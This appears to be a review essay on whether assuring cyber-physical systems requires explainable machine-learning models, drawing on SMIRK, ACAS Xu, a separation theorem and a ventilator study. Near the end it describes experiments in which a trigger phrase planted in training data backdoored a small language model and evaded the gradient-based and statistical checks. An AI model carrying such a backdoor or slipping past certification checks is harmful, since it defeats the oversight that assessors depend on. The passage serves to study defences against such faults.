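# Does safety assurance of cyber-physical systems need explainable machine-learning models?

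## What safety assurance asks of a system that contains a learned model

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and acts on the physical world, such as a car, an aircraft, a robot or a hospital ventilator. Many of these machines now contain machine-learning models, which engineers build by adjusting numerical parameters until a model's outputs fit a large set of examples, rather than by writing rules. The resulting model is often opaque, meaning that people cannot follow its workings by inspecting it. Safety assurance means justifying confidence that a system will cause harm no more often than a stated limit. In *I came, I saw, I certified*, an article on open problems in assuring cyber-physical systems, Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024) argue that it is hard to assure that a system "took a safe decision for the right reasons" because learned models are not fully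 comprehensible. They conclude that robust assurance calls for more explainable models. Other safety researchers disagree. Some treat explanation as one kind of evidence among several, and some rely on guards, proofs or measured performance, which do not require explaining the model.

### Hazards, requirements and tolerable failure rates

Engineers begin safety assurance by considering what harm a system could cause in the world, before they look at its software. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, where risk combines the severity of the harm with its frequency. Engineers search a proposed design for hazards, change the design to remove or reduce them, and search again, because a change can introduce new hazards (a fire-suppression system can also fail).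 This process produces safety requirements, which state what the system must bring about or prevent in its surroundings. Engineers then write specifications, which state precisely what each component must and must not do so that the requirements hold.

Validation checks that the requirements are right for the intended use, and verification checks that the system meets them. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, describe this as the difference between building the right system and building the system right. Suppose a car must brake when a pedestrian is in its path and less than four seconds away. Validation checks whether that rule would keep pedestrians safe, and verification checks whether the car follows it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that verification can in principle be perfect. Validation cannot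 be, because it rests on assumptions about the environment, which are often the hardest part of the whole job to get right.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, began attaching probabilities to system failures in 1982, when designers were adding more and more functions on which an aircraft's survival depended. Its later guidance on aircraft systems, *AC 25.1309-1B*, keeps these probabilities as a supplement to engineering judgement. On Bloomfield and Rushby's rough scale, a failure rate of one in a thousand needs only weak assurance, one in a million modest assurance, and one in a billion strong assurance.

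The strict end of that scale comes from airliners. Regulators require that no catastrophic failure, meaning one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, be expected in the total operating life of all aircraft of a type. That life is 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a rate of roughly one failure in a billion hours. Cars in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. If self-driving cars cut this to one death per billion miles, at an average of 30 miles per hour, they would cause about three deaths in 100 million hours, which Bloomfield and Rushby round to one in ten million. They suspect the public will want something 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers, which would be comparable to the aircraft requirement. They call all these figures speculative, since the right one depends on how many systems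 are in use and what harm each can do.

The methods of assurance depend on how low the system's failure rate must be. When the requirement is modest, engineers can combine statistical testing and operating experience with some analysis of the design. When it is very strict, testing alone would take far too long, so engineers have traditionally relied on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which they lack if it contains an opaque model.

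### A small assurance case

Engineers use an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case. According to the current international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an assurance case contains claims, the argument that supports them, and evidence. Smaller claims support larger ones, and tests, measurements or reviews support the smallest.

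*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an automatic emergency brake that exists only in a simulator. Radar flags an object on a collision course. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, and a second network, an anomaly detector, rejects images unlike those in the training data. The operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which SMIRK may operate, is deliberately limited to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the full safety case has 34 separate items.

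| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| In its design domain, SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent | This holds if SMIRK does not miss pedestrians, does not brake for "ghosts", and works as a whole | The three rows below |
| SMIRK does not miss pedestrians | Misses within 50 m must stay at or below 7% of images | 3.2% in 92,592 test images |
| SMIRK does not brake for ghosts | False detections within 80 m must stay at or below 0.1% per image | 0.015% in 158,066 test images |
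| The parts work together | Braking must start in staged encounters with pedestrians, and must not start for cones, cubes and the like | Braking in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, with 23 collisions avoided; no braking in 13 object scenarios |

Engineers who had not built the model ran the image tests on pedestrian figures that were not in the training images, and this independence is also part of the evidence.

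Without the anomaly detector, the network fails the requirement on false detections, with a rate of 0.21% per image. With it, SMIRK meets the requirement, but the rate of missed pedestrians within 50 m rises from 0.18% to 3.2%. Another requirement allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to contain two or more misses. The measured figure is 2.3%, which exceeds that limit but falls within the 3% limit applied in the test report. An assessor can find this discrepancy without any insight into the network.

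Nothing in the table explains how the network recognises a pedestrian, and Borg and colleagues state that their models do not explain their outputs. The evidence also does not establish a failure rate per hour. Converting misses per image into missed pedestrians per hour requires knowing whether the misses are spread across encounters or concentrated in a few, and 38 simulated scenarios (repeated with small random variations) cannot show which. Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

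### Where the trace from requirement to code breaks

Part of SMIRK is ordinary software. It computes the time to collision from the radar signal and raises an alert when the result falls below four seconds, the threshold given in the requirements. A reviewer can find the threshold in the code, see what happens on either side of it, and confirm that the code matches the requirements.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide this work into three verification tasks. For "intent", engineers show that the specifications capture the requirements. For "correctness", they show that the code meets the specifications. For "innocuity", they show that any other code, such as the unused parts of a software library, has no unacceptable effect.

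The pedestrian network has about 7.5 million parameters, and a reviewer will find no line in it that deals with pedestrians. This is because developers replace the detailed software specification with a representative set of data, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. Their worked example, a camera-based stop-sign detector, gives an idea of how far engineers can still trace requirements from a hazard, in this case a car entering a junction at speed. Safety engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They use the number of signs a car passes to calculate the tolerable chance of missing any one of them. They then use the camera's frame rate and the car's braking distance to set a requirement that the detector correctly detect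 a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres. False detections must stay under 1% of frames. Finally, the engineers convert these figures into a minimum score of 0.90 for mean average precision (a standard measure for object detectors), which the detector must achieve across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage.

This reasoning does connect a crash to a number, but the resulting requirement sets how often the detector must be right about stop signs, and only the labelled examples show which patterns of pixels count as one. The intent task therefore has no detailed specification to examine, and correctness can be measured only as a score on further examples. Innocuity is perhaps the hardest to show, because nobody can identify which parts of a network go beyond the requirements.

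Jia and colleagues identify two problems, a missing specification and opacity, and the opacity makes the missing specification worse. A more explainable model directly addresses only the opacity. Knowing how a detector picks out pedestrians does not settle what should count as a pedestrian. Jia and colleagues do see some indirect help with the missing specification, at least in medicine, where clinicians can look at the factors behind a prediction and judge whether they make clinical sense even when nobody has written the requirement down.

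### What people mean by explanation, and for whom

"Explainable" covers things that differ a good deal in what they could contribute to an assurance case.

An interpretable model, such as a small decision tree or a short weighted sum, is simple enough for people to follow directly. The model is its own explanation, so there is no doubt about the explanation's faithfulness, which is how closely it matches what the model computes. Jia and colleagues caution that even these models become hard to read when they have too many inputs or inputs of very different kinds.

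A post-hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces after training. The common forms are these:

- Feature attribution gives each input a score for its influence on the output. SHAP, a widely used method, treats the inputs as players in a cooperative game and divides the prediction among them like winnings.
- A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For a pedestrian detector, it might be that a lighter coat would have led to a detection.
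- A surrogate model is a simple model that engineers fit to the behaviour of the opaque one, either overall or, as in the method called LIME, around a single input.
- A saliency map is feature attribution in the form of a picture, with the most influential regions of the image highlighted.

LIME and some versions of SHAP need only the model's inputs and outputs. Methods that compute gradients, which measure how the output changes as each input changes, need structural access, meaning the ability to examine a model's weights, gradients or internal activity. Both kinds of method produce an explanation that is separate from the model and can describe it incorrectly.

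Researchers who study internal mechanisms try to find out what the parts of a network compute. They use feature visualisation to construct the image that most strongly activates a chosen neuron. They use concept-based methods such as TCAV to test whether a concept that people recognise is present in the network's internal activity, and how much it matters to the output. This work always needs structural access. It concerns what the network has learned in general, whereas most post-hoc methods explain one output at a time.

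The term "explainable model" usually covers both interpretable models and opaque ones with usable post-hoc explanations, which is one reason people misunderstand each other when they use it.

They are also meant for different readers. Borg and colleagues adopt a definition on which an AI system is explainable only relative to a given audience, and their audience for SMIRK is the assessor of the safety argument. An assessor has to judge a claim about every situation in the design domain, so an account of one image is of limited use. A developer may want to know why the network missed the pedestrian in that image and which training examples contributed to the error. An operator, such as a clinician with a patient on a ventilator, needs help with one decision while there is still time to change it. Sometimes the operator has no time to act. Borg and colleagues judge that a driver could do nothing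 to counteract ghost braking, so an explanation on the dashboard would not reduce that hazard. An investigator has to reconstruct a single accident, and that depends on what the system recorded at the time.

### A collision-avoidance network and a pedestrian detector

Two learned components with nearly opposite properties will serve as running examples.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The logic takes seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its heading, the two speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. It returns one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Designers computed the best advisory in advance for a grid of situations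 and stored the results in five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table has 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 grid points, or nearly 90 million situations.

The tables take up several gigabytes, while a recent flight-management computer has 512 megabytes of memory (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, 2026). Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the tables. Each network has five numeric inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, or about 13,000 parameters. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early tool for proving properties of neural networks, used these networks as its case study, and they have been a common test problem since.

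These networks are opaque because nobody can read a collision rule from 13,000 parameters. Yet they have a complete specification, because the table gives the required advisory at every grid point and the system assigns any other situation to the nearest one. Engineers can therefore list every grid point at which a network differs from the table. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the table. Where the table gives "clear of conflict", the networks agreed with it in 92% to 99% of cases. Where the table gives a turn, they agreed in only 57% to 70%. Some of those disagreements may be mild, such as a weak left turn in place of a strong one. An overall average would have hidden the lower agreement on turns, since "clear of conflict" fills most of the table. The comparison does not show whether the table itself gives good advice, which has to be checked in validation.

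The other example is a camera-based pedestrian detector like the one in SMIRK. Each of its colour images is 752 by 480 pixels, or about 1.1 million numbers, so no table could list the right answer for every possible image. The detector is required to detect pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance", but the requirements don't define a pedestrian in a way that a computer could check. In the simulator, the program that placed the figures in the scene supplies the correct labels, but people would have to label images from a real road. Borg and colleagues also limit the requirement to upright pedestrians, which leaves out anyone sitting or lying on the road.

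## The case that assurance needs explainable models

Sivakumar and colleagues argue for explainable models in a few lines of an article that is mostly about how engineers write assurance cases. They worry that a model may make a safe decision for the wrong reasons without anyone being able to tell. They offer no experiment to support this, and they do not say whether they want interpretable models or post-hoc explanations, or who should read the explanations. They list the lack of formal verification as a separate gap, meaning mathematical proof that a model meets a written property for every input in a defined set.

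A model does not have reasons in the sense that a driver does. Here the reasons for an output are best read as the features of the input that determined it. On that reading, the conclusion needs several premises that Sivakumar and colleagues leave unstated:

1. A model can give safe outputs in tests because of features that merely accompany the ones that matter.
2. In operation these features sometimes come apart, and the outputs then become unsafe.
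3. Assessors cannot detect the problem from the model's outputs.
4. They could detect it from an explanation of the model.
5. No other evidence, such as a proof or a separate safety mechanism, would make up for failing to detect it.

There is good evidence that models learn to rely on features that accompany the target, and fail when those features are absent. The dispute is over whether a model's outputs can reveal this problem, whether explanations would, and whether anything else could.

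### Why good test results may not carry over

The reasons behind a model's decision matter even when the decision is safe, because an assurance case has to cover situations that nobody tested.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images of pedestrians, and 9,900 of them show pavement. Detector A responds to the outline of a human body. Detector B also responds to the outline, but does so reliably only when there is pavement around it. The figures below are invented for illustration.

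| | Detection rate with pavement | Detection rate without pavement | Score on the test set | Score on rural roads, where 20% of pedestrians are near pavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Detector B | 98% | 20% | 97.2% | 35.6% |

The overall test score slightly favours the worse detector. Someone who knew that Detector B depends on pavement could predict its failure on rural roads without testing it there. An engineer could also find the fault by scoring the 100 images without pavement separately, but would first have to suspect that pavement matters. The problem is most serious when the tolerable failure rate is very low, because even rare situations can then account for most of the permitted failures, and a test set may not contain those situations.

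Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, argues more generally that models fitted to data can generalise to more cases of the same kind, while a good explanation also reaches cases of a new kind. For example, physicists predicted black holes from general relativity before anyone had observed one. But Habaraduwa does not think a readable model is enough. The cut-offs in a decision tree are visible, but they do not show why a feature matters or whether it causes the outcome. To trust Detector A on a new road, an assessor needs to know that it responds to body outlines and that pedestrians there will have such outlines. Explaining the model does not help establish the second point, which may be false for a person in a wheelchair or carrying a large box.

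In *Explainable AI*, the engineers Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) make a more recent and more ambitious version of this case. They want certification to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding", and they compare explanation to the structural inspection of a machine. An inspector would check whether a model uses physically meaningful features, respects conservation laws and responds to the small precursors of rare failures. They expect a model that passes these checks to be more likely to generalise, which is plausible, though they do not compare this form of certification with testing. They also concede that a perfect model would not need explaining, because it would never fail, but they call that prospect utopian. On their account, explanation is valuable because evidence about performance is incomplete, so it should be less valuable where other evidence supplies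 what is missing.

Real detectors do behave somewhat like Detector B. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) took photographs that each contained a single labelled object and put the object on a different natural background. Five general-purpose detectors then missed between 90% and 227% more objects than before. Average precision, the usual summary score, did not reflect much of this increase. The detector with 227% more misses kept about 89% of its score, partly because it also made fewer false detections. Pasting an object onto a new background can leave visible traces that might confuse a detector, so Zlotnikov and colleagues also sorted unaltered photographs by how typical the scene was for the object. They report the same pattern there.

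This is good evidence that context affects detection and that an average can hide that effect. It is weaker evidence that anyone needs an explanation of the model, because the researchers found the effect by changing images and counting what the detectors missed.

### Explanation as evidence in a safety case

Borg (2019), in *Explainability First!*, asks what engineers should trace a safety requirement to when a neural network implements it. They could trace it to the code that calls the machine-learning library, the model, its architecture, its weights or even particular training examples. Borg suspects that a safety case might need several of these. Neural networks will sometimes fail on new inputs, and Borg thinks their opacity prevents engineers from analysing when. He concludes that before certification "we first need to find ways to explain why they are safe".

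Explaining why a system is safe is different from explaining its model. Borg presented this argument at a seminar where a working group defined an explanation by its audience and by what it explains. According to the seminar report, *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), an explanation could be of a single decision, a system's general behaviour, a property such as safety, or an accident. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) hold that opaque components make full verification before deployment impossible, and they develop methods for explaining failures after they happen.

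Three years after his seminar paper, Borg was the first author of the SMIRK safety case, an attempt to show an assessor why an emergency brake is safe without explaining its networks. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, so it does not refute the claim that real systems need explainable models. But it shows that engineers can write a complete safety argument without them, so the issue is how much confidence such an argument deserves.

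Explanations can enter a safety case more directly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a "root-cause" argument in which engineers record observed failures, test competing hypotheses about the cause, and show that a change to the system removed the hazard. Interpretability studies can supply some of the evidence. Such an argument is only as good as the explanation in it, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, disagrees with much of the field about relying on explanations of black-box models.

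Rudin wants people to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and considers post-hoc explanations of opaque models a poor substitute. An explanation that matched the model on every input could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong on some inputs (10% of them, if it agrees with the model 90% of the time), and its readers usually do not know which ones.

Even a surrogate model that closely matches the original's outputs can give a false account of how the original works. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly well using race, which the original doesn't use. Similarly, a surrogate for Detector B could match its outputs on the test images almost perfectly using body outlines alone, because pavement is present in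 99% of the images. The explanation would then cite only body outlines, which are a sound basis for detection, and an assessor would not learn that the detector itself depends on pavement.

This argument shows that a simplified explanation must differ from its model somewhere, but the differences may be rare or may not matter for safety. Using an interpretable model avoids the problem, if the model performs well enough. Rudin argues that interpretable models often do when the inputs are already meaningful quantities, such as age or number of arrests, but accepts that deep networks have brought major gains in computer vision.

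Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version of the rule would only oblige organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Neither version forbids an opaque pedestrian detector if no interpretable detector performs as well. The rule would make developers look for an interpretable model first, but it does not imply that a system without one is impossible to assure.

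Rudin gives the example of a network for reading chest x-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images. The word indicated the type of x-ray equipment, not the condition of the lungs. Rudin says this "would never have gone unnoticed" with an interpretable or even an explainable model. According to *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies*, however, the network's performance plummeted when researchers validated it on outside data. The drop was enough to show that something was wrong and to stop anyone relying on the original score, although it did not identify the word as the cause.

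### The separation theorem

Examples like these cannot show whether better statistics might have caught the fault in the original data. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that in some cases no statistic could have caught it.

They call the data on which assessors evaluate a model the certification distribution, P. A "prediction-side certificate" is any quantity that depends only on the inputs, correct answers and model outputs in P. Accuracy and calibration are both examples. Calibration measures whether, for instance, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Coverage, a third example, applies to models that return a set of candidate answers and measures how often the set contains the right one.

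Their "explanation certificate" profiles the model's sensitivity to each input feature by averaging the size of the model's gradient for that feature over a set of reference inputs. Fidelity, F, is the cosine of the angle between this profile and a trusted reference profile. It equals 1 if the two profiles have the same proportions across features.

The theorem holds for any β between 0 and 1 and any γ between 0 and ½. There exist two models, f and f′, a certification distribution P and a deployment distribution P′ such that:

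- every prediction-side certificate has the same value for f and f′ on P;
- F(f) = 1, while F(f′) is at most 1 − β;
- on P′, the accuracy of f′ is lower than that of f by at least γ.

The proof constructs such a pair, which a toy braking system can illustrate. Let x measure how clear the road is, where a negative value means there is an obstacle. The system brakes when its score is below zero. A second input, v, is zero throughout the certification data. It might be a sensor channel that is active only under stress, or a trigger that an attacker planted. The sound model, f, computes its score as x, while the faulty model, f′, computes it as x + 5v.

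| x | v | Score of f | Score of f′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (obstacle) | 0 | −2, brake | −2, brake |
| 3 (clear) | 0 | 3, drive on | 3, drive on |
| −2 (obstacle) | 1 | −2, brake | 3, drive on |
| 3 (clear) | 1 | 3, drive on | 8, drive on |

When v is zero, the extra term is zero and the two models give the same output, but their gradients differ everywhere. The sensitivity profile of f is (1, 0) and that of f′ is (1, 5). With f as the reference, the fidelity of f′ is 1/√(1 + 5²), or about 0.20. A large enough weight on v would bring the fidelity arbitrarily close to zero, which is why the theorem holds for any β.

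To see how much accuracy can be lost, suppose that half of all situations contain an obstacle, that x lies between −5 and 0 when there is one, and that f is always right. Whenever v is 1, f′ drives on whether or not there is an obstacle. If v is 1 in 80% of deployed situations, f′ is wrong in 40% of deployed situations, so its accuracy is 60%, compared with 100% for f.

Shakhovska and colleagues checked the construction numerically on a synthetic problem with an added input, v, that was always zero. The faulty model gave v a weight of 8. The two models had the same accuracy (0.824), coverage (0.882) and calibration error (0.020), but fidelity fell from 1 to about 0.19. When v was no longer zero, the faulty model's accuracy dropped to 0.41.

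They also prove a version in which v varies slightly in the certification data. The prediction-side certificates then differ slightly, and the difference shrinks to zero as the variation does. In their numerical check, the coverage gap stayed below 0.005 for standard deviations up to 0.1, while the fidelity gap stayed near 0.4.

### What the theorem does and does not prove

The theorem rules out a safety case based only on output statistics from the certification data. A better statistic will not expose the fault, and neither will another million samples with v = 0. Any monitor that uses only those data will raise an alarm for the faulty model exactly as often as for the sound one. Reading the weight on v does expose the fault, so structural access can provide information that the sampled outputs do not contain.

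Shakhovska and colleagues have shown that structural access to the model is useful. This is a weaker requirement than explainability, because a person does not have to understand the model. A short program could list every input that never varies in the data but has a non-zero weight, and it would flag f′ even if nobody knew what x and v stood for. The explanation certificate is itself a number that a program compares with a threshold.

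The certificate also depends on choosing the right reference. In the toy system, f is sound by assumption. Suppose instead that v comes from a second, reliable sensor that reads 1 only when the road is clear, and that x sometimes indicates an obstacle that is not there. Then f′ is the better model, but its fidelity to f is still 0.20. The gradients show that the models differ, but identifying the faulty one requires a specification, or at least knowledge of what v means.

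Other methods can also find the fault, and gradients can miss it. For example, suppose another faulty model has the score x + 10·max(0, v − 0.5). The extra term is zero until v passes 0.5 and reaches 5 when v is 1, so the effect at v = 1 is the same as before. But at v = 0, the gradient with respect to v is zero, so it doesn't reveal the fault.

| Check | Score x + 5v | Score x + 10·max(0, v − 0.5) |
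|---|---|---|
| Output statistics at v = 0 | Misses the fault | Misses the fault |
| Gradients at v = 0 | Finds it | Misses it |
| Gradients averaged over v from 0 to 1 | Finds it | Finds it |
| Output test at v = 1 | Finds it | Finds it |
| Proof covering all v from 0 to 1 | Finds it | Finds it |

A single test at x = −2 and v = 1 exposes either fault, because the system keeps driving towards an obstacle. The tester does not need access to the weights but must be able to choose inputs from outside the certification data. The theorem does not rule out such a test, because it concerns only statistics on P. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that assessors who cannot inspect a model cannot certify it against such faults before deployment "under the theorem's information constraints". That qualification is essential because an outside tester who can submit any input is not under those constraints.

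Such testing works in the toy system because there is only one unusual input to try. If a fault appeared only for one particular combination of 20 on-off inputs, the tester might have to try up to about a million combinations, and with 50 inputs, about a million billion. A camera image has far more than 50 inputs. The freedom to choose inputs therefore helps only if the tester has some idea which ones might reveal a fault.

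A proof does not need that idea, because it covers a whole range of inputs at once. Suppose engineers require the score to be below zero whenever x is between −10 and −1 and v is between 0 and 1. For the sound model the highest possible score is −1, so the proof succeeds. For both faulty models the highest is 4, and a verification tool would return x = −1, v = 1 as a counterexample. The tool uses the weights, but nobody has to interpret them. The property must cover v = 1, because all three models satisfy a version restricted to v = 0. Engineers must also be able to write the property down, which nobody has managed for "contains a pedestrian".

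The gradient rows of the table show that structural access does not guarantee detection of a fault either. At v = 0, the second faulty model has the same profile as the sound one, (1, 0). If v takes values spread evenly from 0 to 1, the gradient is 10 for half of them and 0 for the rest, so it averages 5 and fidelity falls to 0.20 again. The formal proof in the paper's supplement does use reference inputs that vary every feature. This makes the comparison with prediction-side certificates somewhat unfair, because the explanation side is allowed inputs that the prediction side is not. Given the same reference inputs, an assessor could also tell the two models apart by comparing their outputs.

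Shakhovska and colleagues ran into this limit in their own experiment. They trained a small language model to predict which Telegram messages people would forward widely, and planted a trigger phrase in some of the training examples. When a fifth of the examples in one class contained the phrase, adding it to other messages made the model give the attacker's chosen answer 99% of the time. Coverage on clean messages barely changed, and the gradient-based explanations, which they also computed on clean messages, did not reveal the trigger either. They report this as a boundary case.

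Explanations partly revealed a similar attack on a simpler, linear model. As the attacker planted a cue in more of the training messages, the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%. The prediction-side measures gave no warning, since accuracy on validation data containing the same cue rose from 0.73 to 0.89 and coverage stayed on target. The explanation profile did drift further from its reference, from 0.10 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 means no change. But this was still below the limit of 0.20 that Shakhovska and colleagues set for their certificate, so the compromised model would have passed. An unattacked model trained on only 300 messages drifted further, to 0.33, because the measure responds to changes in how a model decides whether or not an attacker caused them.

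### Testing for the right reasons from outside

Assessors can learn about a model's reasons by deliberately changing its inputs and observing its outputs. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot policies, learned models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a policy can succeed at a task while ignoring the evidence that should guide it. For example, a robot whose gripper has closed on nothing may lift it anyway, because lifting always followed closing in the training demonstrations.

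Liu and colleagues make two kinds of edit to an input. One should leave the action unchanged, such as adding an object away from the robot's path. The other should change the action by a known amount, such as naming a different object in the instruction. They measure R, how far the action moves when it should not, and S, the fraction of the required change that the policy makes when it should move. They then combine the two:

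score = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A policy that ignores its input has R = 0, which looks ideal, but it also has S = 0, so its score is zero. The score therefore keeps a low R from being mistaken for good performance. When the researchers removed the robot's wrist camera, a distracting object drew the robot away in only 12% of trials, down from 68%, but the robot also picked the requested object in only 48% of trials, down from 88%.

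The results support the worry about test performance. Increasing the number of ordinary demonstrations from 125 to 1,000 raised task success from 30% to 48%, but raised the average score only from 0.21 to 0.25. After the most training, the robot still lifted an empty gripper in 80% of trials. Across 36 trained policies, the score predicted failures in trials designed to expose shortcuts better than task success did, with a rank correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.31.

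So assessors can sometimes detect wrong reasons without inspecting the model's internals. The premise that outputs cannot reveal them holds for ordinary data but is too strong in general. However, the method cannot find a dependence that nobody suspects. Liu and colleagues were looking for three known kinds of shortcut and designed edits for each. An explanation might suggest further candidates, which is probably the best remaining argument for having one. There are early signs that access to a model's internals helps with robot policies. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) traces visual shortcuts to the early layers of several models, and its measure of their internal representations, which can be computed without running the robot, correlates with their behaviour. But the shortcuts it names, viewpoint and background, are already familiar, so it does not yet show that such access can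 reveal an unsuspected cue.

Whatever the method, somebody also has to decide which reasons are right. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) argues that researchers too readily dismiss background cues as spurious, even though context often helps to identify an object correctly. A shape half hidden behind a parked car is more likely to be a person if it is at a crossing, and a careful driver would use that information. Detector B's fault is that it depends on pavement so heavily that it misses people in plain view. A safety case would have to set a limit on this dependence, and an explanation of the detector does not supply one.

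Why a model gives the right output matters more when engineers can check less of its behaviour directly. Engineers can compare an ACAS Xu network with its lookup table at every grid point, and at those points it makes no difference why the two agree. No such table exists for camera images, so an assessor has to infer how a pedestrian detector will behave on nearly all of them, and that inference depends on why the detector gets the tested images right.

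## The case that explanation is useful evidence but not a requirement

An explanation can help an assessor make that inference without being the only evidence for it. Researchers at the University of York, including the safety specialists Yan Jia, John McDermid and Ibrahim Habli, have developed this position over several papers. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanation methods have a valuable role in assuring medical models but are "not sufficient in themselves". Evidence can be necessary without being sufficient, so this conclusion leaves open whether an assurance case could do without explanation methods. Their main example is a neural network that predicts when a patient is ready to come off a ventilator. They set out part of its safety argument claim by claim, so readers can check how well each claim would be supported without an explanation.

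### What explanation can support at each stage

Jia and colleagues divide the life of a model into four stages of development, followed by operation.

| Stage | What engineers need to show | Explanation methods that can help |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | The data are correctly formatted, complete, accurate, relevant and balanced | Prototypes, which are typical examples that summarise a large dataset |
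| Choice of algorithm | The choice weighs performance against explainability | An interpretable model, if one performs well enough |
| Model learning | Training reflects the safety requirement | Adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors) and influential instances (the training examples that most affect a prediction) |
| Verification and validation | The model performs well | None |
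| | The software is correctly built and gives repeatable results | None |
| | The output has a valid clinical basis | Feature ranking |
| | The model does not rely too heavily on one input | Counterfactuals |
| Operation | A clinician has good grounds to act on a prediction | Feature ranking and counterfactuals for that patient |

Jia and colleagues see no role for explanation in checking that the software is correctly built. Engineers already have methods for that, such as formal specifications, test coverage and automated code analysis. Most explanation methods do not apply at the data stage because there is no model yet, but they think justifying the data can matter at least as much as explaining the model.

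They would choose an interpretable model over an opaque one that performed about equally well. But they reject the blanket statement that deep networks are unsafe, because they connect safety with performance, robustness, data management, user interface design, and separate safety controls, as well as explainability.

For clinical validation, they prefer a ranking of features to a set of extracted rules. Clinicians can agree more easily on which factors matter than on exact rules, and may distrust a rule even when it is right for every patient in the test data.

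### The ventilator study

A patient on invasive ventilation has a tube in the windpipe. If clinicians remove it (extubation) too early, they may have to put it back urgently, but waiting too long prolongs the patient's risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement is therefore that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". Every hour, the network takes 25 features, such as age, heart rate and ventilator settings, and predicts whether the patient will be ready within the next hour.

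To build the model in *Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jia, Kaul and colleagues (2021) started with 8,860 admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They excluded 4,643 admissions with missing or erroneous values. They also excluded 1,521 patients who were not successfully discharged, 249 who needed the breathing tube back within 48 hours, 137 who had spent less than eight hours on a ventilator, and a few who were not adults. That left 2,299 admissions, of which they used 1,839 for training, 229 for tuning and 231 for testing.

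They compared a convolutional network, a type of neural network common in image analysis, with five other models. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Jia and colleagues repeated the comparison in their later paper on safety assurance.

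| Model | AUC, later paper | AUC, 2021 | Accuracy, 2021 | Recall, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.923 | 0.94 | 86% | 86% |
| Logistic regression | 0.827 | 0.83 | 82% | 84% |
| Support vector machine | 0.826 | 0.61 | 70% | 61% |
| Decision tree | 0.808 | 0.74 | 81% | 74% |
| Simpler neural network | 0.784 | 0.76 | 85% | 76% |
| Random forest | 0.748 | 0.77 | 87% | 77% |

The safety argument uses these AUC scores to justify an opaque model, since the convolutional network beats logistic regression, the best interpretable model, by about 0.1. However, the 2021 figures suggest that the gap may be smaller. AUC is almost identical to recall (the share of positive cases a model finds) for the five other models, but 0.08 higher for the convolutional network. This pattern would arise if the researchers had averaged recall over both classes and calculated AUC from yes-or-no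 answers for the other models but from graded output for the convolutional network. On yes-or-no answers, the convolutional network would score about 0.86, compared with 0.83 for logistic regression. This is an inference from the published figures, but if it is right, the case for choosing the opaque model is much weaker.

A second problem is that the test set contains no patients whose extubation failed. Jia, Kaul and colleagues excluded them before dividing the data, because clinicians may have removed the tube too early and given the model a bad example to learn from. The test score therefore provides little evidence about premature extubation in the patients most likely to suffer from it, and no explanation of the network can supply that evidence.

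### Tracing a prediction to its training data

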